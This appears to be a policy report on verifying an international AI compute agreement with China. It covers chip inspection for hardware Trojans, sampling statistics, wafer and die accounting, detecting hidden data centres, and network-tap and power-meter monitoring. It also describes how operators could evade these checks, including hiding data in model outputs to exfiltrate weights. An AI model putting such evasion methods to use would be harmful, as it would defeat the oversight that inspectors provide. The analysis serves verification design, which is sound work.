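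Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell to get a clean map of its vias, then compared every suspicious cell with those maps. This method caught all the original changes, so better software would have caught the three missed earlier.

But Dorschel and colleagues also found that every library contained cells with different functions that look the same or nearly the same from the back. The 28 nm library had the most. The red team chose its substitutions at random. An attacker who chose them carefully could change what a circuit does without visibly changing it, and sharper pictures of the same kind would do little to reveal the change.

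The remedy adds little to a chip's area or power use if designers apply it early. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software to avoid the confusable cells in a 28 nm processor, which increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. An agreement could make avoiding these cells a design rule for the security module.

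### Whether the methods reach SMIC's chips

Each of the Ascend 950's dies is roughly 190 to 420 times as large as the areas Puschner and colleagues examined, and its transistors are much smaller. SMIC's 7 nm-class process also uses FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin of silicon, which are shaped differently from the transistors in all four test chips. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers on taking chips apart that stated the manufacturing generation, and only four of them dealt with FinFETs.

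The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English, and commercial laboratories are more advanced. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found that SMIC had made its processor on a 7 nm-class process. But finding a hidden change takes more work than identifying a process, because an inspector has to compare every cell rather than take a few measurements.

If the microscope needs pixels 1 nanometre wide and spends 2 microseconds on each, imaging one layer of a 400-square-millimetre die (4 × 10^14 pixels) would take roughly 25 years. A microscope with 100 beams would take about three months per layer, and the die has many layers.

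Baker and colleagues propose stripping each of several identical dies to a different layer and photographing them all at once. This saves time but requires more microscopes and destroys more chips. RAVEN, an American intelligence research programme, funded work on analysing entire 10 nm chips with a many-beam microscope. Engineers who built on that work have published pictures of one layer in a region 64 by 50 micrometres, about 1/125,000 of the area of an Ascend 950 die.

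Inspectors could instead photograph only the security module. If it occupied 1 square millimetre, the 100-beam microscope would need less than six hours per layer. Photographing the module is probably the most an agreement could require for every sampled chip. Inspectors would still need to examine a much larger area of a few dies to check that the module was not a decoy and that no other circuit bypassed it.

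X-rays can show a chip's layers without stripping them. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, describe tilting and rotating a chip in the beam of a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. A computer reconstructs the wiring from how the X-rays scatter. As a test, their team put a small flaw in the design file of a 16 nm chip, and the mismatch with the X-ray image was obvious.

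Speed is again the problem. Scanning a region 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 19 nanometres took 60 hours. At that rate, scanning a die the size of the Ascend 950's would take more than 2,000 years. Levi and Aeppli expect brighter sources and better optics to increase the amount of useful X-rays by up to 10,000-fold one day. The full increase would cut the scan to about 80 days.

Researchers have X-rayed chips as advanced as SMIC's, but only in tiny pieces. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* reports that researchers have imaged AMD Ryzen processors, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, in enough detail to see individual transistors. The sharpest images so far have a resolution of 4 nanometres, but researchers had to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres wide out of the chip (Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*).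 Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgraded synchrotron could in theory reduce to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

A year later, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, still considered such methods too slow for inspecting microchips at scale. Machines that fit in an ordinary laboratory are even slower. The photon-counting detector in the 2026 work took just over 10 hours to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip, though its developers think they could have done it in under two hours. For now, X-rays are best suited to re-examining small areas that already look suspicious.

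### How many chips to take apart

Inspectors would not need to destroy many chips. If a share *p* of the chips is altered and inspectors choose *n* at random, each choice misses the altered ones with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1% of chips altered, 459 samples give a 99% chance of finding one. That is 0.03% of Huawei's expected output in 2026.

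The right sample size depends on how many altered chips would make cheating worthwhile. The next table uses the earlier estimates of how many average Ascend chips a 90-day training run needs and assumes that the cheater takes them all from the 1.5 million chips Huawei may make in 2026.

| Size of secret run, in operations | Altered chips needed | Share of output | Samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
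| 10^25 | 6,300 | 0.42% | 1,095 |
| 10^26 | 63,000 | 4.2% | 108 |
| 2.7 × 10^26 | 170,000 | 11.3% | 39 |

The 100-beam microscope would take about 25 days per layer to photograph 108 security modules of 1 square millimetre each. Spreading the altered chips over three years would not help the cheater much if inspectors took 108 samples every year, because the larger total sample would make up for the smaller share of altered chips.

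The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only a share *s* of them, the chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. With *s* at one half, inspectors need 919 samples instead of 459 to catch cheating that affects 1% of chips. If the microscope cannot show the change at all, *s* is zero and no sample is large enough.

The samples also have to be independent. A rigged mask affects every wafer it prints, so 459 dies from ten wafers are closer to ten samples than to 459. If 1% of wafers came from rigged masks, ten wafers would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them. Inspectors should take a few dies from many wafers throughout the year.

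The most serious weakness of sampling is that a cheater may keep altered chips out of the sample altogether. Suppose Huawei made 1.4 million chips with the agreed features for inspectors to sample, and another 100,000 without them at a different site. Inspectors would find no altered chips even if they took apart all 1.4 million. To make this kind of cheating harder, inspectors could choose wafers during production and later select more chips from data centres, checking that each was on the factory's list. But sampling can only show that the declared chips have the agreed features, so inspectors would need a separate count of wafers and dies to show that no other chips were made.

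### What the pictures miss

Two chips can look identical but behave differently because their doping differs. Doping is the small amounts of other elements that a fab adds to silicon to control how it conducts. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that microscopes can in theory reveal malicious doping, but finding it in a large modern chip is extremely difficult. Some newer electron-microscope methods make doping visible. Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and hard to apply evenly across a whole die, so inspectors would probably have to limit them to the circuits that create and store keys.

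Dorschel and colleagues deliberately left such changes out of their experiment and considered only an attacker who swaps standard cells. They argue that no practical defence exists against a fab that can change anything it likes. A fab acting on government orders might be able to do so, which is worrying for an agreement. Electrical tests and power measurements could expose some altered circuits, but a change that takes effect only after a rare trigger can pass them. Inspectors would also want to watch the doping steps, which means more time inside the fab.

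Firmware is easier to check. The first code a chip runs could be written to report a false fingerprint of itself, so Baker and colleagues suggest physically scanning the memory that holds it. This is easiest when the code is part of the chip's permanent wiring. After the scan, inspectors could rely on that small piece of code to measure the larger programs that start after it.

Keys need supervision at the moment the factory creates them. If a factory machine generated each secret key, it could keep a copy, so the chip should create its own. The procedure could run as follows:

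1. The chip creates its secret key, mixing in random numbers from both states, and stores it in its fuses.
2. Each state adds the matching public key and the chip's identity number to its own list.
3. Each state sends a fresh challenge and checks the signed reply.
4. The factory sets the fuses that decide who can sign firmware, then permanently closes the test connections that could read the secret key.

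This works only if the chip really mixes in the states' numbers and doesn't leak the result. Both depend on a small set of circuits, which would be the best ones to examine under a microscope. Inspectors would also need to examine the equipment at the key-writing station, since it could open a test connection before the last step. Both states can remove a leaked key from their lists, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but only once they know it has leaked.

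### Getting into the factories

American inspectors who followed wafers through an SMIC fab to check whether the chips matched a layout would also see the fab's yields, its bottlenecks and the foreign machines it depends on. American officials could use this information to tighten export controls. Huawei's own fabs would be at least as sensitive.

China could reasonably demand the same access to the factories that make American chips, most of which belong to TSMC. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design advanced chips that TSMC makes, mainly in Taiwan. The United States cannot promise Chinese inspectors entry to a Taiwanese factory, because TSMC and Taiwan's government would have to agree. Both would find it extremely hard to admit officials from a state that claims Taiwan as its territory. The United States has more say over TSMC's plant in Arizona, but opening only that plant would leave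 out most of the chips. The visits would also expose the designs of TSMC's other customers and manufacturing methods that American export controls are meant to keep out of China.

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often make up for immature technology, but they accept that governments may find such access politically difficult. Full access to chip factories may be too difficult. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might trust a third party more than each other's officials, or that a national inspection office could employ citizens of other countries. Neutral inspectors would ease the problem of entering Taiwan, but they could still learn trade secrets.

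A less intrusive plan would keep inspectors out of the production area. They would choose dies as they left the fab, seal them and take them to a laboratory that both states supervise. This gives up the checks on masks and doping. It also doesn't protect the layout, since taking a die apart reveals almost everything about it. The laboratory could keep the pictures inside a closed computer that reported only whether they matched the approved design, like the information barriers in nuclear inspections. But false alarms would make this hard, because people would have to look at the pictures to dismiss them, and a whole Ascend 950 die would produce about 150,000 at the rate Puschner and colleagues found on the 28 nm chip.

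It is probably better to put the keys and signing circuits on a small separate die made on an older process. In a red-team exercise, the blue team photographed a 65 nm chip in 23 hours and found every change, with only six false alarms. A fab in a third country could make the small die with inspectors from both states present, so neither SMIC nor TSMC would have to open its most advanced lines. The accelerator could still feed the small die false data, so some checks on the main die would still be needed. Inspectors would also have to watch the packaging plant attach a small die to every accelerator, including any that the maker had not declared.

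## Counting chips so that none are made outside the agreement

Inspectors could keep a good count of new Chinese AI chips if Beijing let them into its factories, but even a small error could hide enough chips for a large training run. Chips made before an agreement would be harder to account for, because no complete record shows how many there are or where they are.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI chips into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They ask how far the compute threshold can fall before each becomes unmanageable, and conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first to do so.

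Once a chip is in a monitored building, inspectors can watch it whatever the threshold is, and as a last resort they can cut the building's power. They can also follow each new chip from the fab to its data centre. But they have to find a hidden chip before they can do anything about it. As the threshold falls, they also have to look for smaller sites, which are harder to find because they use less power, employ fewer people and look more like ordinary buildings.

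### A supply chain inside one country

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about tracking new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates advanced packaging. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the HBM. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at these companies.

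A chip can be made entirely in China. SMIC prints the dies on older lithography machines, CXMT and XMC make the memory, and companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian can do the packaging. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that those fabs together could produce more than SMIC in 2026.

That is still a short list, so counting is practical. But when TSMC makes a die for Nvidia and SK Hynix supplies the memory, the records are in Taiwan and South Korea, outside the direct control of both Washington and Beijing. When SMIC and CXMT supply Huawei, all the records are in China. Beijing could order every company to falsify them in the same way, and only Beijing could halt production. The main difficulty is how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine.

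Tracking chipmaking machines would also work less well. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could prevent secret chip production for years, but SMIC already makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV. According to Patel and colleagues, ASML's older NXT:1980 machines can make such chips at higher cost, and export rules in 2025 still allowed them into China. Inspectors would therefore have to track those machines too, including the ones that make ordinary chips.

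### Counting wafers and dies

Suppose inspectors want to check how many Ascend 950s Huawei makes in 2026. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million, each with two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres, so Huawei needs 2.14 million working dies. The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer of diameter *d* is roughly

π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*)

where *A* is the area of a die and the second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 of these dies. If half of them work, Huawei needs about 30,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so the Ascend 950 would take up about 4% of a year's capacity.

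Suppose the inspectors count every wafer correctly but know only that the yield is between 50% and 55%. If the true yield is 55%, Huawei can declare 2.14 million working dies and keep another 214,000 without reporting them. Those are enough for 107,000 chips, or about 54,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

Each percentage point of yield therefore corresponds to about 11,000 H100-equivalents. The 50% yield is an assumption. Huawei would need 43,000 wafers at the 35% yield implied by the earlier example of a Chinese phone chip. SMIC's engineers are working to raise the yield, so an estimate from January could be wrong by June.

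Packaging failures add uncertainty. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes for older Ascends, Huawei needs about 37,000 wafers at the 50% yield. If only 15% really fail, Huawei could hide another 67,000 chips.

Inspectors could avoid estimating yield by accounting for every die. Each wafer holds 143 dies, so inspectors would have to find all 143 in finished chips, storage or scrap. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium, and call any shortfall "material unaccounted for".

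Huawei could try to hide its 214,000 extra dies by declaring them scrap. If it took them away, the scrap pile would be 214,000 dies short. If it left them in the pile to collect later, one in ten dies there would work, and inspectors who tested 44 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that worked. They could then watch the factory crush the rest.

Crushing rejected dies is important because partly defective dies can still work. Huawei already sells 950s with different numbers of working cores, and a die too weak to sell might be useful in a secret cluster. The method would also reveal SMIC's yield to American officials.

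Inspectors would have to count every advanced wafer SMIC makes and examine a random selection, including wafers not declared as Ascends. If SMIC secretly used 1% of its advanced capacity for Ascend 950s and recorded the wafers as phone processors, it could make about 257,000 chips, or 130,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could easily detect this on any wafer they examined, because an Ascend die is about three times the size of a Huawei phone processor.

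### Memory, packaging or logic wafers

| Where inspectors count | Ascend chips covered | Main ways around the count |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | All | False yields, wafers recorded as other products, undeclared production lines |
| HBM | The 910C and 950DT, but probably not the 950PR | Chips with slower memory, smuggled or stockpiled HBM |
| Packaging | All | A secret packaging line |

HBM looks like a good thing to count because it is scarce. Epoch AI assumes that each 950DT Huawei ships this year has four stacks, so 320,000 of these chips need 1.28 million stacks. To turn its hidden dies into 107,000 more chips, Huawei would need another 428,000 stacks, which would raise its HBM use by a third. Inspectors with a good count of HBM would probably notice the increase.

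But Huawei could use the same dies in the 950PR, which probably uses memory like that in phones. At 128 gigabytes each, 107,000 of these chips would need about as much memory as a million 12-gigabyte phones. Chinese companies make hundreds of millions of phones a year, so the extra demand would be very hard to spot in CXMT's sales.

The 950PR makes up 70% of the Ascend 950s that Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, so tracking HBM is already a poor way to count these chips. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that it will again use memory as slow as the 950PR's, but notes that a severe shortage could change those plans. Strict limits on HBM would create such a shortage. The limits would still restrict work that needs fast memory, such as generating long answers, but would do less to prevent the main stage of training.

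HBM production is also becoming spread across more companies. The established foreign makers drill and stack their memory dies themselves, while Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are developing these steps for CXMT's wafers. Inspectors would have to follow the wafers between companies and also watch for disguised HBM imports. Patel and colleagues say two distributors supplied China with HBM attached to non-functional chips, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory.

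Packaging is the best place to register chips, because it is where dies become a finished product that can be identified. Every Ascend 950 has two logic dies that a packaging plant must join, whichever memory the chip uses. Packaging is a worse place to prevent secret production, because a secret packaging line would be much easier to build than a secret fab. Chinese companies have packaged chips for decades, and Epoch AI finds that China can still import most of the tools even for advanced methods of stacking dies.

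Logic wafers are the best basis for the main count because every accelerator needs them and the factories that make them are the hardest to hide. Inspectors could register the finished chips at the packaging plants and check the totals against the count of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Following chips to the data centre

Scher and Thiergart propose several records to track chips from fab to data centre. Key factories would register with a central inspectorate, and companies would document each transfer and storage of components. A register would also list the owner and location of every AI chip and be updated with each sale. They rate this register as highly feasible within a year.

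Inspectors would check the records with cameras, stock audits and interviews with factory staff. They could also compare a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult where old and new chips, or AI and non-AI chips, share a building. Many Chinese data centres probably have this mix, since Chinese companies use several generations of Ascend and Nvidia chips.

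Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips over searching for data centres. Over 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors would waste much of their time on irrelevant buildings, some of which run classified government networks. There are also far fewer advanced fabs to monitor than data centres.

For China, the records need to overlap. If SMIC reports sending 2.14 million dies to a packaging company, that company's receipts should match, and its finished chips should match the register of owners. Beijing could still falsify all the records together, but it would have to keep several companies' stock, shipments and staff consistent with the false numbers.

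### How likely a secret fab is

A secret fab would not need a large output. Making enough Ascend 950s in a year to equal 100,000 H100s takes about 5,600 wafers at 50% yield, or fewer than 500 a month. SMIC's advanced capacity is more than 100 times that.

Even a small fab needs nearly the full range of machines, along with clean rooms, specialised gases and experienced engineers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for leading AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for several years. Scher and Thiergart think that building a whole chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult and that whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose it. But they worry that highly capable AI could eventually help a state find other ways to make chips.

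China is better placed than almost any other country to make chips outside an agreement. According to Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools to use in its own fabs and to copy, and it works through a growing network of shell companies. They estimate that buyers may have diverted over $30 billion of imported tools from their stated destinations. But they also mapped much of Huawei's fab network from outside China, which suggests that even a well-funded effort leaves plenty of evidence.

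A completely secret fab therefore seems unlikely in the next few years. China could more easily hide production inside a known fab. The 500 wafers a month would be less than 1% of SMIC's advanced output, and a nominally independent company could make them in a factory declared for older chips. Inspectors should have the right to visit any fab with suitable lithography machines, whatever its owner says it makes.

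### Chips made before the agreement

The first count would depend on declarations by companies and governments. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. But a state that expects an agreement can start hiding chips during the negotiations.

The hidden chips could also become more useful over time, because algorithms probably improve faster than hardware wears out. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

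ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders. Leaving just 6% of them off its declaration would hide about 108,000, enough for a 90-day run of about 2.9 × 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of China's total are much too uncertain to reveal a gap that small.

Ownership records would help, though they are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China without a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips worldwide to about a million, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

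That limit depends on the recorded owners still having their chips, and a chip recorded in Malaysia may be running in China. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents in indictments and news investigations, less than half its estimate of total smuggling into China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, or about the price of nine H100s each on average, and chips that arrive in such small lots are hard to trace.

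Their owners also have a good reason not to declare them, because Washington could use the declarations to prosecute suppliers or blacklist buyers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a deadline, which American politicians who campaigned for export controls might find hard to accept.

Older Ascends may be easier to count than smuggled Nvidia chips because many of their parts came from abroad. TSMC should know how many dies it sold to the shell company that supplied Huawei, and Samsung should know how much HBM it sold to Chinese customers. Patel and colleagues estimate that China's stockpile of foreign HBM was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Inspectors could use the foreign companies' records to set a ceiling on how many 910Cs Huawei built from that stockpile, without relying on Huawei. Smuggled memory would raise the ceiling, and no similar foreign record exists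 for chips made entirely in China.

### How small a hidden site can be

Satellites and electricity records can help find undeclared sites. The next table combines the physical signs described by Koopmanschap and Barten with the largest training run each site could complete in 90 days at 35% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs from outside | Largest 90-day run, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
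| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 2.7 × 10^23 |

Data centres are much harder to detect below about 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where cooling towers would stand out because few buildings that small have them. Equipment at smaller sites looks ordinary. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test is too small to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

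The power figures are for Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Horinger data centre needs about 2.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 10-megawatt site with similar Ascend chips would have only about 3,600 H100-equivalents, just about enough for a 90-day run of 10^25 operations. Less efficient chips are easier to find because they use more power for the same computing capacity, but this advantage will shrink as Huawei's chips improve.

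Electricity records are a weaker clue. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories. The records also belong to utilities, which in China would need the government's permission to share them. A state could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors produce more than 100 megawatts of electricity, enough for tens of thousands of H100s.

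All of this is less reliable if a state deliberately hides chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but don't rule it out. A state might also hide chips in underwater data centres, but according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether these could be large enough to train leading models. Ground sensors can help find underground sites by detecting vibrations from fans and compressors, but someone has to place them nearby, so inspectors need to suspect a location first.

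A state could also divide its chips among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, working together on a single run. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government could easily afford it.

Some proposed limits are so low that one small site could break them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which about 370 H100-equivalents can complete in 90 days. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. The research institute MIRI, whose staff wrote the draft, acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*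 that the treaty did not deal adequately with training spread across clusters too small to register.

Satellites are unlikely to find clusters that small, so inspectors would depend much more on what people tell them. Splitting a training run among 20 sites makes each site harder to see, but it also requires 20 sets of builders, electricians and technicians who might talk. Scher and Thiergart recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, and suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could help develop leading AI models or chips. In China, whistleblowers would need a safe way to reach foreign inspectors, and Beijing would have to agree not to punish them.

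## Checking how chips are used without trusting the chip

Inspectors could check what the Ascend chips in a known data centre are doing with cameras, power meters and copies of network traffic, without relying on the chips' own reports. This is called off-chip verification. It works on chips already in use, but its margin of error could hide a medium-sized training run.

### Why it suits Chinese chips

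With a separate meter or network device, inspectors would not have to trust keys and firmware that Huawei controls, or replace chips whose security features have flaws. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The separate device can be simple, slow and made on an old process, and each state can take samples apart.

Separate devices could also be ready sooner than new features inside AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that engineers might design, build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work, while a new chip feature would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Several months seems optimistic for a whole system, since the report lists much of the network hardware as unfinished research. Harack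 and colleagues think states cannot yet verify detailed rules on data-centre computing but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

| Method | Inspectors record | Inspectors infer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Fingerprints and times of data crossing a link, or samples of the data | Whether the declared work explains the traffic | Secret work stays on links without taps, or its results leave inside ordinary output |
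| Power meters | Electricity used by each server or chip | How long and how hard the chips worked | The operator exaggerates how much chip time the declared work needed |
| Cameras and visits | Equipment, cables and people's movements | Whether anyone has added or altered hardware | Someone hides a small device or cable |
| Sample reruns | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Whether the declared training produced the declared model | False records survive the rerun, or honest results do not match |
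| Jointly verified data centre | The results of agreed tests | Whether a secret model or dataset follows the rules | One state breaks the security, or a test leaks secrets |

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. On optical fibre, it can be a passive splitter that diverts 5% or 10% of the light. A tap on copper is more complex, because it has to read the signal and send it on again.

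*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, April 2026) estimates how much taps would add to the cost of a data centre. Tapping its connections to the outside world would add less than 0.01%, tapping the storage network about 0.3% to 0.5%, and tapping the optical links between AI chips 0.2% to 1.5%.

Outside connections are cheap to tap because they carry little data, which Cankaya estimates at about 600 gigabits per second for 200,000 GPUs serving a chatbot. The chips exchange far too much data with each other to store it all, so a switch would connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. During training, the chips exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how the model's weights should change. Even one captured block of gradients is distinctive enough to compare with the declared run.

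The tap can send inspectors a fingerprint of the data and a timestamp, so they don't need to see the data itself. The operator keeps the original. If inspectors later question a fingerprint, the operator has to produce data that matches it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for the cluster's outside connection that works even if neither state trusts the other's processors. The inspectors' processor computes the fingerprints, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that processor sends, so the operator can recompute each fingerprint and notice any extra data. The gateway also sends packets on a fixed schedule and fills optional header fields with random numbers that both states help choose, which makes it harder for the operator to hide messages in the packets' timing or headers.

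The answers an AI model sends its users are harder to police. Inspectors who rerun a model have to tolerate small differences in its answers, and an operator could use those differences to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden data would add up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is the worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the operator controls every answer.

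Making the answers exactly reproducible would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has released software that does this for a leading model, supposedly with little loss of speed. But taps on the outside connection can only make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building. To detect the training itself, inspectors need evidence from inside.

### Power meters

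Electricity use shows whether chips are busy, but it does not directly show how much useful computing they do. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. They suggest counting the hours that the chips were active and comparing the total with the hours that the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

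If inspectors assume the best achievable utilisation, an operator can't blame missing hours on inefficient software. But an honest operator with poor software would fail the test, so the inspectors might have to help improve that software.

Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the energy used, but the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the clock speed and the temperature. Or they could look for patterns typical of training. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* describes a classifier that recognises training with 98.2% accuracy when the operator acts in good faith. But the classifier relies on readings from software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them. Readings from separate meters, or from probes that pick up the chips' electromagnetic emissions, would be harder to fake.

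Counting the chips in a job is a poor way to tell how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart rate this method's feasibility as low because a state can act as a single customer and divide a large job into many innocent-looking ones.

### Cameras and inspectors

Taps and meters are useful only if the inspectors know about every cable and power supply. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to spend a lot of time at a site at first, checking the equipment and its connections against a declared plan. They would return when the operator replaced hardware or the other state raised a suspicion, and would also make random visits. Between visits, cameras, radar and sound sensors could detect tampering without revealing what the chips were computing.

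A small radio transmitter or a signal sent through the power lines could still get past them. But people would have to set up either one, and some of those people might talk. Baker and colleagues think states could introduce interviews and whistleblower programmes sooner than other methods. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, so a large secret project may have many potential witnesses.

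Ordinary encrypted messages may not protect a whistleblower whose computer and home are under surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator regularly send many employees to a building secured by the inspectors, for private visits of equal length, so that nobody can tell who made a report. This might work less well against a small team of carefully chosen loyalists.

### A data centre that both states have verified

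Inspectors need somewhere to examine models and data that the operator wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country, where both states inspect the equipment and nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. The operator brings the original data and the inspectors bring their tests. The computers check that the data matches the recorded fingerprints, run the tests, release only the results and then erase the data.

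Baker and colleagues describe a smaller version in which the inspectors supply and run the computers, while the operator guards the building and limits what information leaves it. In both versions, each side controls what matters most to it.

Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to the security problems. The most capable intelligence agencies can probably break into any civilian AI data centre that exists today. Each state might therefore insist on the right to erase the machines in an emergency. The tests would also work less well on AI agents that use the internet, because a model can send or receive hidden information through outside websites.

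If the automated tests gave an unclear answer, human experts could look at the data. Unlike a computer's memory, theirs can't be erased afterwards, so in an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues treat this as a last resort.

### A declared run from start to finish

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a Chinese company declares a run on 16,384 Ascend 950DTs, enough to fill two of the 8,192-chip systems Huawei plans. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, the run would use about 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

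1. The company gives the inspectors fingerprints of its code and training data. Both states contribute random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the data, which makes it much harder to prepare false records in advance.
2. Every hour, the chips save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the partly trained model. A tap on the storage network records its fingerprint and the time. Other taps record random samples of the gradients passing between chips.
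3. Each day, the inspectors choose one of the previous 24 hours at random. The company sends the checkpoints from the start and end of that hour to the jointly verified data centre, along with the code and data. The computers there check them against the fingerprints.
4. The inspectors' own chips load the first checkpoint and repeat the hour of training. At the same efficiency, 683 Ascend 950DTs could do this in a day.
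5. The computers compare the result with the company's second checkpoint, and compare the gradients with the samples from the taps. If the two results differ slightly, the computers check whether the difference is larger than honest repeats produce.
6. At the end, the inspectors compare the declared operations with the chip-hours on the power meters.

Over 90 days, the inspectors would rerun 90 of the 2,160 hours. If 5% of the hourly records were false, the inspectors would have a 99% chance of choosing at least one false record. But a company that joined the records of two different runs would create only one false hour, which the inspectors would have about a 4% chance of choosing. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every hour with checks that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

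The company might also submit code that appears to train a model but actually copies prepared weights hidden in the training data. Inspectors could require the code to keep the forward pass, backward pass and update separate. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own data during the run, so nobody can fix the order of the data beforehand.

The rerun shows that the declared training happened. Showing that the chips did nothing else depends on step 6. The meters would show 35.4 million chip-hours. If 35% were the best achievable utilisation, the declared run would account for all of them. If a skilled team could reach 45%, the run would need only 27.5 million, and the other 7.9 million would be enough for a secret run of 6.4 × 10^24 operations. That is well below this agreement's limit, but it would break a treaty that banned runs above 10^24. Samples from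 taps inside the cluster could reduce this uncertainty.

### Tapping Huawei's links

Taps placed only between Huawei's planned 8,192-chip systems would miss the traffic inside each system, and so would a replacement network card. Cankaya raises the same problem with Google's systems of more than 9,000 AI chips, which could complete a leading training run without sending any traffic past such taps.

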